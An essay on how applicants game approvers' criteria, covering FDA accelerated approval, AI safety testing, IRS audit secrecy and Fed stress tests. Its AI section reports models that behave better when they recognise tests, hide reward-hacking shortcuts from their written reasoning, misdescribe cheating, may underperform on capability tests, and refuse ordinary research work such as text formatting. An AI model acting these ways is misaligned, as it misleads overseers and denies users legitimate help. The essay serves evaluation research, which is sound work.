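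Counting patients gives a more favourable picture than counting drugs. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, published in December 2025, estimated that 178,708 people on Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, had received cancer drugs early through the programme. About 80% of them took a drug for a use that the FDA later converted to regular approval, and 17% for a use that was later withdrawn. By 2020, however, the withdrawn uses accounted for 26% of that year's patients. Many conversions rest on surrogates, so the 80% includes patients whose drug had not been shown to help people live longer or better. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that a quarter of the drugs scored low even on a broader scale of clinical benefit when the FDA converted them.

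### Aducanumab

The most disputed accelerated approval was for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug from the American company Biogen. It clears plaques of the protein amyloid from the brain. Biogen ran two nearly identical phase 3 trials with about 3,300 patients in all, and stopped both in March 2019 when an early analysis predicted failure. More complete data then showed a benefit at the high dose in one trial, where patients declined 0.39 points less on an 18-point scale than those on placebo, or 22% less. In the other trial, patients on the high dose did very slightly worse than those on placebo.

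Biogen said that a change in the rules partway through had given more patients in the successful trial the full dose. FDA staff were divided, and the agency's statistical reviewer was unconvinced. In November 2020, none of the 11 members of an advisory panel agreed that the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 through the accelerated route, using the loss of plaque as a surrogate, and three panel members resigned.

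Supporters argued that patients with a fatal disease and few options should be allowed to take a chance on a drug that clearly removed amyloid plaque. Opponents replied that earlier drugs had reduced amyloid without slowing the disease, and that about 40% of patients on the high dose had swelling or bleeding in the brain, though often without symptoms. They also objected to the procedure. FDA officials had told the panel that they were not using amyloid as a surrogate, so the panel never properly debated the criterion used to approve the drug.

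Later evidence has strengthened the case for the surrogate more than the case for aducanumab. In 2022 a similar drug, lecanemab, slowed decline by 27%, or 0.45 points on the same scale, in a trial of about 1,800 patients. Doctors still disagree about whether a family would notice a difference that small. Medicare refused to pay for aducanumab outside clinical trials, and in 2024 Biogen dropped the drug and ended the confirmatory trial before it could show whether the drug worked. The 2026 draft guidance addresses conflicting trials like aducanumab's. Under this guidance, Arnold & Porter explain, a sound trial that finds no effect can cast doubt on a positive one unless the company has a clear and compelling explanation for the difference.

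### Confirmatory trials since the 2022 reform

Companies used to have little reason to finish confirmatory trials quickly, because their drugs stayed on sale in the meantime. *National Comprehensive Cancer Network Guideline Recommendations of Cancer Drugs With Accelerated Approval* describes long delays in these trials and slow withdrawals when they failed. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants approval. Companies must now report their progress every six months, and they break the law if they don't pursue the trial diligently. Congress also shortened the procedure for withdrawing a drug, which an agency spokesperson told the Associated Press would let the FDA act "more quickly" (Medical Xpress, 2024).

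Requiring confirmatory trials to start early is sensible. The study of approval times found that these trials finished sooner if they had begun before the accelerated approval. Once a drug is on sale, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might not receive it.

The FDA first used the new withdrawal procedure on melflufen, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. In its confirmatory trial, patients on melflufen lived a median of about 20 months, against 25 on the comparison drug, although chance could explain the gap. The FDA formally proposed withdrawal in July 2023 and made it final in February 2024. Under the old procedure, the FDA had taken two and a half years to withdraw Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. Melflufen was an easier case, since its maker had already stopped selling it in the United States.

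Withdrawals of cancer drugs were already getting faster before the reform could have had much effect. *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (American Association for Cancer Research, 2024) reports that, for drugs approved between 2013 and 2017, the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6, while the time to conversion to regular approval rose from 1.6 years to 3.6. Drugs approved since the reform have had less than four years to finish their trials, so it is too early to say whether more of them help patients.

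The new powers also cover only accelerated approvals. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a July 2026 study of approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades. Most were regular approvals that extended a drug to a new use based on a surrogate endpoint, so the accelerated programme's duty to confirm the benefit did not apply to them.

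## Do AI safety tests still measure safety when developers and models can anticipate them?

Both the company that builds an AI model and the model itself can anticipate a safety test. The model may recognise the test and behave differently because of it, whereas a drug acts on the body in the same way whether or not its maker will show the results to a regulator.

In the United States and Europe, no agency has to approve a new AI model before its release. The company usually decides, so it is both applicant and approver. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), safety tests help determine whether a model is ready, which safeguards it ships with and what the next round of safety training should cover. Outside evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test some models before release, but they normally can't block it. Six companies have also promised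 the White House they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

The European Union comes closest to having an approver with legal powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test for and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning risks of harm on a very large scale. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can release a model before the Commission has looked at it, so the process is more like a tax audit than a drug approval.

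Much of the evidence the Commission sees will come from tests that companies ran themselves, and the science behind some of those tests is young. The EU's code of practice for these models lists loss of control, where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a model, as one of four systemic risks to assess. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of traits that could lead to it, such as deception and self-preservation. The studies covered models available up to mid-2025, and none earned a high rating for external validity, how well a result carries over from the test to ordinary use. A high rating may be impossible for the most dangerous traits, since nobody can responsibly give a model a real chance to cause a catastrophe.

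### The best of 27 versions

A developer that runs many tests on many versions of a model can choose which results to publish. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a ranking that companies like to advertise. The ranking measures users' preferences, not safety, but outsiders could study how companies used it.

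In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 model versions on the site before releasing Llama 4. A company could publish the score it liked best and withhold the others. If all 27 versions were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average, even with honest votes. This is the regressional failure described at the start, and it gets worse with every version the developer adds.

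The versions probably did differ, and picking the one that people really prefer improves the product in that respect, but only if the public gets that version. As with Kingspan's insulation, Meta's good result came from a different product than the one the public got. Its best-known entry, an experimental version tuned for conversation, reached second place, while the version that people could download came 32nd.

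The site's operators replied that any developer could submit more models. That may make the contest fairer between companies, but it doesn't correct the winning score. Retesting the chosen version on new questions would correct it, because luck in the first round doesn't carry over to the second.

Outsiders can rarely tell how many versions of a model a company put through its private safety tests. Even if a new model is exactly as safe as the old one, it will score better on about half of the tests by chance. If the company publishes only those results, the new model will look safer even though every published number is true.

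Public records give little protection against this. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 100,000 published results from 635 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some of these differences may be innocent, since small changes in how someone runs a test can change the score. But 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. These figures cover benchmarks of all kinds, so the figures for safety tests alone could differ.

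Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, weeks after releasing the model, according to Kahn and Nolan in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. By then, outsiders who found a gap in the testing could no longer influence the decision to release it.

### Training on similar material

A developer can also raise a score by training the model on material that resembles the test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* measured this on a benchmark that imitates Chatbot Arena but uses an AI judge in place of the voters. A model won 23.5% of its comparisons when trained without Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mix. The Arena data did not raise the model's score on a standard test of knowledge, so the gain seems to have been specific to the Arena.

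Some of this anticipation is unplanned. Researchers publish test questions and answers, which a model may later encounter in its training data or while searching the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a benchmark of hard web searches whose answers had leaked into academic papers and blog posts. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 also worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Doing so takes considerable skill, but it doesn't demonstrate the search ability that the benchmark was designed to measure.

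A score can also rise because the test measures the wrong thing. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared many models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability, which the researchers estimated from standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Many of the safety scores correlated closely with ability. A company could therefore have reported progress on safety just by building a more capable model.

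A safety benchmark can be useful even if scores on it rise with general capability. Anthropic gives a question about the right dose of a drug as an example of a risky request, and a model that knows more pharmacology will probably answer it more safely. But a model that would deceive its users will also know more pharmacology as it becomes more capable. To judge whether a model will use its abilities well, an approver needs a test that the model can't pass just by being more capable.

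Later work has found related problems in tests of more specific traits. Some researchers have tested whether models understand their own situation, for example that they are AI models and how people use them. Uuk and colleagues point out that these tests can't cleanly separate this understanding from memorised facts. They found the strongest evidence in tests where researchers gave a model a chance to deceive someone and observed what it did, although even those tests used artificial settings.

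### Google's accidental penalty

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and evaluators read it for signs of cheating. As with any other criterion, training can make this reasoning unreliable as evidence.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut earns the reward without properly doing the task, for example by writing a program that only satisfies the grader's checks. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut, or by taking it without mentioning it in its reasoning.

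*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's full report. During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end.

An evaluator who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, although it had probably increased. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46.

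The penalty seems to have caused the silence about shortcuts, because mentions of them stayed roughly constant in a similar run without access to the model's reasoning. The run with the penalty was small and did not feed into any product, so the same mistake might have a bigger or smaller effect in a large model. Dragan and Popa cite it as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Under this policy, developers have to leave some alarming text alone during training, but the text stays useful to people who need to know what the model is doing.

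### How evaluators measure awareness

Models, like developers, can anticipate tests. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Evaluators can measure it by asking the model whether it is being tested, by looking for unprompted mentions of testing in what it writes, or by examining the activity inside its network.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to judge whether 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from tests or real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. Models and people did better on tasks where an AI agent takes a series of actions than on ordinary chats. The models could also often identify what a test was for.

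AISI used a similar method to check how realistic its own tests were. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models working as research assistants inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. Another AI model played the user and made up the results of the assistant's actions. To make the simulation convincing, the team copied the tools and message formats of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

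The team then took summaries of real tasks that AISI staff had given Claude Code, ran those tasks in the simulation, and showed models a real transcript beside a simulated one. The best model identified the simulated one 62% of the time, and most did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, so the simulated surroundings were fairly convincing. But the models could still tell the sabotage tests from real work, often because the tests involved higher stakes and more sensitive subjects.

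Better simulation may not remove this second clue. Few people have yet asked an AI model to retrain its own successor, so a model has reason to doubt any such request. Souly and colleagues argue that this matters less if the real task would look just as suspicious. A model that expects a test whenever the stakes are high would then be equally cautious in tests and in real use.

Asking a model whether it is being tested may suggest the idea, so the team also counted how often models brought up testing unprompted.

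| Model | Mentions a possible test, without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, pre-release version | 12.7% | 17.1% |

The Opus version mentioned tests about half as often as Sonnet but was slightly better at recognising them when asked, so mentioning tests less often may not mean a model is worse at recognising them. GPT-5 never mentioned tests, but it wrote little while it worked and AISI couldn't read its full reasoning.

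The simulation's design can also lower the count. If the model refuses a task or says it suspects a test, the AI playing the user can rewind the conversation and try another approach. Reporting only the final attempts would favor conversations in which the model didn't voice suspicion, so AISI's results table averages all attempts, and the team reports the final ones separately.

Newer models seem to be more aware that they are being tested. Anthropic looks for this awareness inside the network, where it may appear even if the model writes nothing about it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes results from the company's November 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the test transcripts, the internal evidence connected awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. OpenAI's report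 on GPT-6.2 Astra, from the same month, also describes more signs of awareness than before. Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also recognize tests, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

The choice that awareness influenced might have been to behave better, to behave worse, or to tell the user that the situation looked like a test, so the 43% is not a rate of misconduct. As cheema objects, Anthropic gives little indication of which it was or how large the effect was. Outsiders need both to know how far to trust the other safety results.

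### What a clean result leaves open

AISI found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models it tested. An AI grader flagged a few cases, but every one that staff checked was a false alarm. The models may have had no tendency to sabotage research, or they may have had one that didn't show because they suspected a test or would act only when confident of not being caught. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't rule out the second possibility.

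Suppose an evaluator sees misconduct in 20 of 1,000 test runs, a rate of 2%. If the model behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test, the rate in ordinary use should also be about 2%. But if the model recognised 800 of the runs as tests and behaved perfectly in those, all 20 cases came from the other 200, and the rate in ordinary use could be 10%. If the model recognised every run as a test and behaved perfectly, the evaluator would see no misconduct, but the test would set no upper limit on the rate in ordinary use.

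Excluding the runs in which the model mentioned a test doesn't solve this. In some of the remaining runs, the model will have been aware of the test without mentioning it. The runs that look most like tests also probably contain the strongest temptations to misbehave, so the excluded and remaining runs differ in more than what the model believed.

Refusals also limit what the tests can measure, because a model that refuses at the start never reaches the point where it could quietly do the work badly. Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 often declined to help with AISI's research tasks, for example when the aim was to make a model less inclined to preserve itself. Outside the test, Sonnet 4.5 twice refused to help AISI's staff with their own research, once over a simple text-formatting job. Two anecdotes are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the refusals weren't limited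 to the evaluation.

Awareness of being tested can distort tests of ability in the opposite direction. When an evaluator tests whether a model could help someone make a weapon, a low score is reassuring, and a model that recognised the test might do worse than it could. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance together in its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

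### Changing what the model believes

To test whether a model behaves well only when observed, an experimenter has to change what the model believes about the situation while keeping the task the same.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested whether telling a model that it is being evaluated changes how often it cheats. The test used a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark that measures how agents behave. The line cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The post calls its results very tentative, since they come from a couple of days' work and this comparison used a single task. If they hold up, a low cheating rate on a recognisable test is weaker evidence of good ordinary conduct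 for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1.

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) got a different result in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They gave agents long tasks in which the agents had to decide how to respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle. Telling agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but they did much better when told the correct purpose of the evaluation and much worse when told a wrong one.

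The two results may be compatible. The line in peralice's experiment announced a test and also hinted that it was about behaviour, and that hint may have caused most of the effect. A model may treat a restriction as part of the problem to solve if it believes the test is of programming skill, but as the thing being tested if it believes the test is of safety. Differences between the models could also explain the contrast.

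If the extra line changes nothing, being tested may not affect the model's behaviour, or the model may have recognised the test before it read the line. Comparing the test with real use helps distinguish these explanations. Hsu and Arnesen made this comparison and found that all six models they studied made the right decision less often in the tests than in comparable real work. The gap was largest for models that often misstated what the test was for.

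So a model's awareness of being tested doesn't always inflate its scores. A developer that read only these test scores would have underestimated how well its agents behaved at work. Underestimating is safer than overestimating, but the scores are still a poor guide. Making the test's purpose clearer could raise them without changing how the agents behave for customers, and they might not reflect real improvements in behaviour.

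Researchers can also try to suppress a model's awareness of being tested by finding a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes tests from real use and reducing it while the model works. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misconduct became more common in some tests. If behaviour gets worse, awareness was probably preventing some misconduct. But the pattern may also carry other information, such as whether a situation is dangerous, and reducing that could explain the change instead. Evidence from several methods is therefore more convincing than a large effect from one. Researchers can also replay real conversations, which give the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

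### When passing the test makes a model safer

A model that notices a test may not change its behavior. AISI saw models mention that a scenario might be a test, then carry on and later reason confidently as if it were real. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and says it is fine for the model to point out that it suspects a test. If a model did behave the same way regardless, evaluators could accept any level of test awareness.

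Safety tests of a model's conduct mostly measure how it behaves rather than how skilled it is, and a capable model can usually behave well when it detects signs of a test. Driving tests have a similar limitation, since every learner knows when the test is taking place. They still work for steering and parking, which nobody can do well just by wanting to pass. They work less well for speeding, because almost anyone can keep to the limit for 40 minutes.

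Training towards a test can improve a model rather than game the test. If a company finds that its model gives dangerous advice about medicines and trains it to stop, the higher score reflects a better product, provided the change extends to situations that the training didn't cover. In Brazil, pupils who prepared for a broad school-leaving exam seem to have learned things that were useful at college. A varied enough safety test might have the same effect on a model, while a fixed list of 500 forbidden requests might teach it only to refuse those 500.

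*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) examined whether training could reduce covert misconduct, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The researchers trained OpenAI models to consult written principles against such behaviour before acting, then evaluated them on a wide range of tests that differed from the training. In OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

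A drop that large on unfamiliar tests is good evidence that the training did more than teach the models to pass one test. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they were being tested. When the researchers varied the models' awareness of being tested, they found that awareness reduced misconduct and its absence increased it. They could not rule out that awareness explains part of the improvement, so 0.4% may underestimate the rate of misconduct in ordinary use, though the true rate could still be far below 13%.

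The same problem appears in a newer model, Fable 5.2. On an unfinished benchmark of opportunities to cheat, it cheated about 10% of the time on average, against about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. peralice at first suspected that Anthropic had more or less solved this kind of cheating. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose grader had exploitable flaws, and it misdescribed some of its solutions in ways that had made the cheating look like a grader's mistake. peralice tentatively concludes that the model lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and that it has improved greatly only on traps it can recognise.

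In practice, a developer can check whether an improvement on the test also appears in real use. Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI is starting to track the difference between test results and real use. The comparison requires real cases that closely resemble the test, which are easy to find for ignored warnings but scarce for sabotage of safety research.

Developers could also give models less information for recognising safety tests. Later models learn from the papers and blog posts that describe these tests. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, suggests removing details of specific tests and monitoring from training data, at least for potentially dangerous models, but says the case for this still rests heavily on intuition.

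## Can an approver protect its criteria by keeping them secret?

If AI models behave better on tests they recognise, evaluators have a reason to keep those tests secret, as other approvers have long done with their criteria. The IRS doesn't tell taxpayers how it picks returns to audit, and for years the Federal Reserve didn't show banks the full models it used to test them. Secrecy can reduce gaming, but it also burdens honest applicants, and it becomes less effective as forecasts of the approver's decisions improve.

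### Why uncertainty spreads effort

Suppose a builder has ten hours left to spend on a house's plumbing and wiring. Each hour adds 1.2 points to the quality of the plumbing or 1 point to the quality of the wiring. The inspector has time to check only one of them, and passes the house if that one scores at least 5. If the builder knows the inspector will check the plumbing, he can pass by spending a little over four hours on it and none on the wiring. If the inspector chooses by tossing a coin, a builder who neglects the wiring fails half the time, but one who spends five hours on each scores 6 for plumbing and 5 for wiring, and passes either way.

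Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, analyse a worker with two tasks who alone knows which is easier. Under a transparent pay rule, the worker concentrates on the easier task. If the employer leaves it unclear which task will earn more, a worker who dislikes risk does some of both. Ederer and colleagues identify conditions under which opaque schemes do better than transparent ones.

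The dislike of risk matters because their worker's pay rises with performance and has no pass mark. Without a pass mark, a builder who spent all ten hours on plumbing would score 12 or 0, averaging 6, while one who split the hours evenly would average 5.5. A builder who cared only about the average would therefore spend all ten hours on plumbing. The uncertainty that leads cautious builders to spread their effort also makes them worse off, including those who are honest.

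The builder in this example knows everything about the inspection except how the coin will land. A secret rule is harder on applicants, because they can't plan to meet a standard they haven't seen. If they fail, they can't show that the approver misapplied the rule or that the rule is bad. Former officials and well-connected consultants may know roughly what the rule is, and can sell that knowledge to applicants who can afford it.

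### The IRS's audit scores

Since 1969, IRS computers have scored individual tax returns for audit. The main score, called DIF, rates how likely an audit is to change the tax due. Staff review high-scoring returns and decide which to audit. The IRS tells taxpayers that the score exists but not how it works, and a 1981 law lets it withhold its selection standards if releasing them would seriously impair tax enforcement.

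The IRS keeps secret the formula it uses to select tax returns for audit, and this secrecy is easier to defend than most. A taxpayer who knew the formula could reduce a false deduction until it no longer drew attention. Honest taxpayers don't need the formula, because they can work out what they owe from the public tax code.

Secrecy can also hide the approver's own mistakes. In 2023, Hadi Elzayn and colleagues used confidential IRS data to estimate that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Much of the gap arose among people claiming a tax credit for low-paid workers, whose returns the IRS largely selects with a system other than DIF. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers inferred it from names and addresses. The agency acknowledged the disparity within months and promised changes. Independent researchers needed access to the data to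 find the problem, but the IRS didn't have to publish a formula.

### What banks could see of their stress tests

The Fed's annual stress test estimates how much large banks would lose in a severe recession. It combines 21 models to project each bank's capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, over nine quarters. Since 2020 the result has helped set how much capital the bank must hold. For example, if a bank's capital would fall from 13% to 10% of its risk-weighted assets, and a year's planned dividends equal 0.5% of those assets, the bank needs a buffer of 3.5% on top of the minimum.

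The banks couldn't calculate this buffer themselves. According to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), the Fed gave only a broad description of its models until 2018. From 2019 it explained some equations and showed how the models treated hypothetical loan portfolios, but it still didn't reveal the models fully. Unlike the audit score, the hidden models determined what the banks had to do, so a bank considering a new kind of lending had to guess how much extra capital the Fed would later demand.

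*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) gives a theoretical reason why a regulator might not want to keep its test secret. In the paper's model, revealing the test leads banks to game it, but secrecy can make them avoid investments that would benefit society, for fear of failing the test.

Suppose a set of small-business loans would earn a bank $4 million if it passed the test and cost it $10 million if it failed. With a 30% chance of failing, the bank would lose $200,000 on average, so it wouldn't lend. If an easier test cut the chance to 20%, the bank would gain $1.2 million on average, so it would lend. The regulator can therefore get the bank to lend by easing the test, without revealing anything. But Leitner and Williams find that some disclosure may still be best, for example when a shortage of capital wouldn't do much harm. Their argument doesn't support full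 disclosure in every case, and they don't estimate how much real banks would game a published model.

### The Fed's case for disclosure

In December 2024 the Fed announced plans to open up the tests, and banking groups sued it that month for more transparency and a say in the rules. They complained that opaque models had produced volatile results (Hintze, 2026). Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, largely agreed with the critics and objected to "the absence of any meaningful appeals process" (ABA Banking Journal, 2025).

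In October 2025 the Fed published its stress test models, including their equations and coefficients, and proposed inviting comments every year on the test scenarios and on any material change to the models. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) argues that disclosure could help banks plan their lending, help investors judge banks, and help academics and others find errors in the models. The last reason answers Kupiec's complaint, in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, that confidentiality had prevented anyone from independently checking the models' accuracy.

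The Fed acknowledged that disclosure would also help banks arrange their assets to suit the test. For example, a published model might predict that some loans would lose 4% in a recession when a bank's own analysts expect 8%. The bank could move $50 billion into these loans from others that would lose 8% on both estimates. This would cut its predicted losses by $2 billion without making it safer. Every other bank could read the same model and buy the same loans, so a mistake in the model could weaken many banks at once. The Fed calls this risk "model monoculture".

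The Fed proposed two date changes to limit gaming. It would test banks' balance sheets as of 30 September instead of 31 December, so that it could publish the year's scenarios for comment after the balance sheets were fixed. It would also choose the date for testing banks' trading positions from a full year instead of a five-month window, which makes it harder for a bank to look safe only on the test date. These changes help against temporary adjustments but do little to stop a bank from permanently moving into loans whose risk the published model underestimates.

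### The critics' reply

Governor Michael Barr voted against the proposal. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) objects that the Fed did not try to estimate how far gaming would lower capital. He expects banks to complain about models that are too strict and keep quiet about models that are too lenient, so that repeated comment rounds gradually weaken the test. He adds that if disclosure turns out badly, the Fed can't "un-disclose" the models until they have materially changed.

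Barr also worries that the models will become outdated, since each material change now needs a public consultation. The Fed's own proposal cites a precedent in which the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two big American mortgage companies, wrote a detailed stress test into its rules. Scott Frame and colleagues found in 2015 that the regulator had left the model and its parameters unchanged for as long as the rule was in force, and had assumed too mild a fall in house prices. The test badly underestimated the losses that led to the companies' rescue in 2008. That failure didn't require any gaming. A regulator could also let a secret model become outdated, but it can fix one without first consulting the companies affected.

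Barr also calculated that three sets of proposed model changes would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test, equal to about $115 billion. This figure estimates the effect of changing the models, not of banks learning about them and gaming the test. The Fed expected a fourth change to offset much of the increase.

An approver could instead make less depend on the test. Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025) reports that Barr suggested the Fed set capital levels separately from the test results and tailor them more closely to each bank. Banks would then have less reason to game the test, and the Fed could keep varying it. But supervisors would need some other basis for setting capital, and banks might find the supervisors' judgement as hard to predict as the test.

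### Where the stress-test rule stands

In February 2026 the Federal Reserve voted to keep banks' existing capital buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones from models that reflected public comments (Federal Reserve, 2026). Barr dissented. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, he described the frozen buffers as the stagnation he had predicted (Barr, 2026).

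*Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the banks' combined capital fell by less in the June test than in any other since the 2020 reform. Like a rising pass rate, that result alone can't show whether the banks were safer, the test was milder, or the banks had adapted to it. Barr had already said that the year's model changes made the test less severe.

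The Fed adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The rules closely follow the proposals. According to a Chinese-language news report (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*), banks with large trading businesses will face two simulated market shocks each year, and only the one causing the larger loss will count. From 2028 the Fed will average each bank's two latest results to set that bank's capital buffer. It expects the reforms to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

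The second shock makes it harder to prepare for a single scenario. Averaging makes planning easier, but it also halves the effect of a newly discovered risk on the buffer in the first year. Christopher Appel of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, thinks the Fed should stop using the test to set capital and use it to find weaknesses instead. The rules are too new for anyone to know whether disclosure has improved banks' lending or encouraged gaming.

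### How quickly a secret rule leaks

Applicants can learn something about an approver's rule from its decisions, even if the approver publishes nothing about it. Suppose an application passes if its score reaches a hidden threshold, which could be any of 1,024 values. An applicant tries a score in the middle. If it passes, the threshold is in the lower half, and if it fails, the threshold is in the upper half. Each later try halves the remaining range in the same way. Ten tries are enough to find the threshold, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves 1.

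Applicants who pool past decisions need fewer tries of their own. The threshold must lie above the highest score that failed and no higher than the lowest score that passed. If 100 past scores are spread at random over the range, the gap between those two scores is about 20 values wide on average, and an applicant can find the threshold in four or five more tries. With 1,000 past scores, the gap is about two values wide. The FDA's published rejection letters can speed up a search in the same way.

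Real approvers check more than one thing, which slows an applicant's search for the criteria. With ten hidden thresholds, an applicant who starts from a submission that passes can find them all in about 100 tries by varying one item at a time. If the approver reveals which items failed, ten tries are enough, because the applicant can search for all ten thresholds at once. Fairness usually requires an approver to give reasons, which helps applicants find the thresholds faster.

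The search also depends on how easily an applicant can try again. An applicant can easily send an insurer another letter, while a bank takes one stress test a year. A single taxpayer learns little from not being audited, since the IRS audits so few returns. A company that prepares millions of returns and helps customers through audits can learn much more, and some tax software already offers to estimate the risk of an audit.

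Some applicants therefore work out the secret criteria before others. In Frankel and Kartik's model, discussed earlier, the approver loses information when applicants differ in their ability to game the criteria. Their ability differs if large firms have worked out a rule and small firms haven't. At that point, publishing the rule would at least give everybody the same knowledge.

### Tests that applicants haven't seen

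An approver can also publish what it tests for and hide only the questions until the test, which is called a *held-out test*. A learner driver, for example, knows that the driving test covers parking and junctions, but not which junctions. Applicants can prepare for such a test only by learning the subject.

If an approver keeps its questions secret, outsiders can't check whether the questions are fair or the marked answers correct. The approver can reduce this problem by letting an independent auditor see the questions, or by publishing them once they are out of use. When an evaluator tests an AI model that runs on the developer's computers, the developer may also be able to record the questions, so they stay secret only if the developer agrees not to look at them.

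Scores also reveal information about hidden questions. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt showed in 2015 how a contestant could climb a competition's leaderboard without learning anything about the task. On a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the contestant submits 200 sets of random answers and keeps the roughly 100 that score above half. Submitting the most common answer to each question from those sets then scores about 60%. On new questions, the same method would score about 50%.

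Blum and Hardt's remedy is to report a new score only when it clearly beats the contestant's previous best. An approver can also limit resubmissions. Three tries would narrow the 1,024 possible thresholds only to 128. But a limit can delay an honest applicant who made a small mistake, and a large company might avoid it by applying through subsidiaries or submitting slightly different products.

Repeated testing may do less damage in practice than in theory. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a machine-learning website, where contestants repeatedly checked their scores on one hidden dataset before a final ranking on another. They found little evidence that the repeated checks had substantially inflated the scores. However, most of these contestants were trying to build good models, and the final ranking on fresh data rewarded them for it. An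 applicant who only needs to pass the first test has less reason to avoid tailoring a submission to that test.

Using new questions in each test makes most of what applicants have learned about the old ones useless. Someone has to write the new questions, though, and a product that scores 70 one year and 75 the next may have improved or may have been given easier questions. Testers can repeat a few old questions to compare the two years, but those are the questions most likely to have leaked.

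Random selection doesn't require secret test items. An approver can publish 1,000 items and draw 20 for each applicant after the product is finished. A product that fails 10% of the items has about a 12% chance of passing all 20, and about a 0.5% chance if the approver draws 50. Drawing more items is more work for the approver, but drawing fewer leaves more to chance, so two equally good products can get different results.

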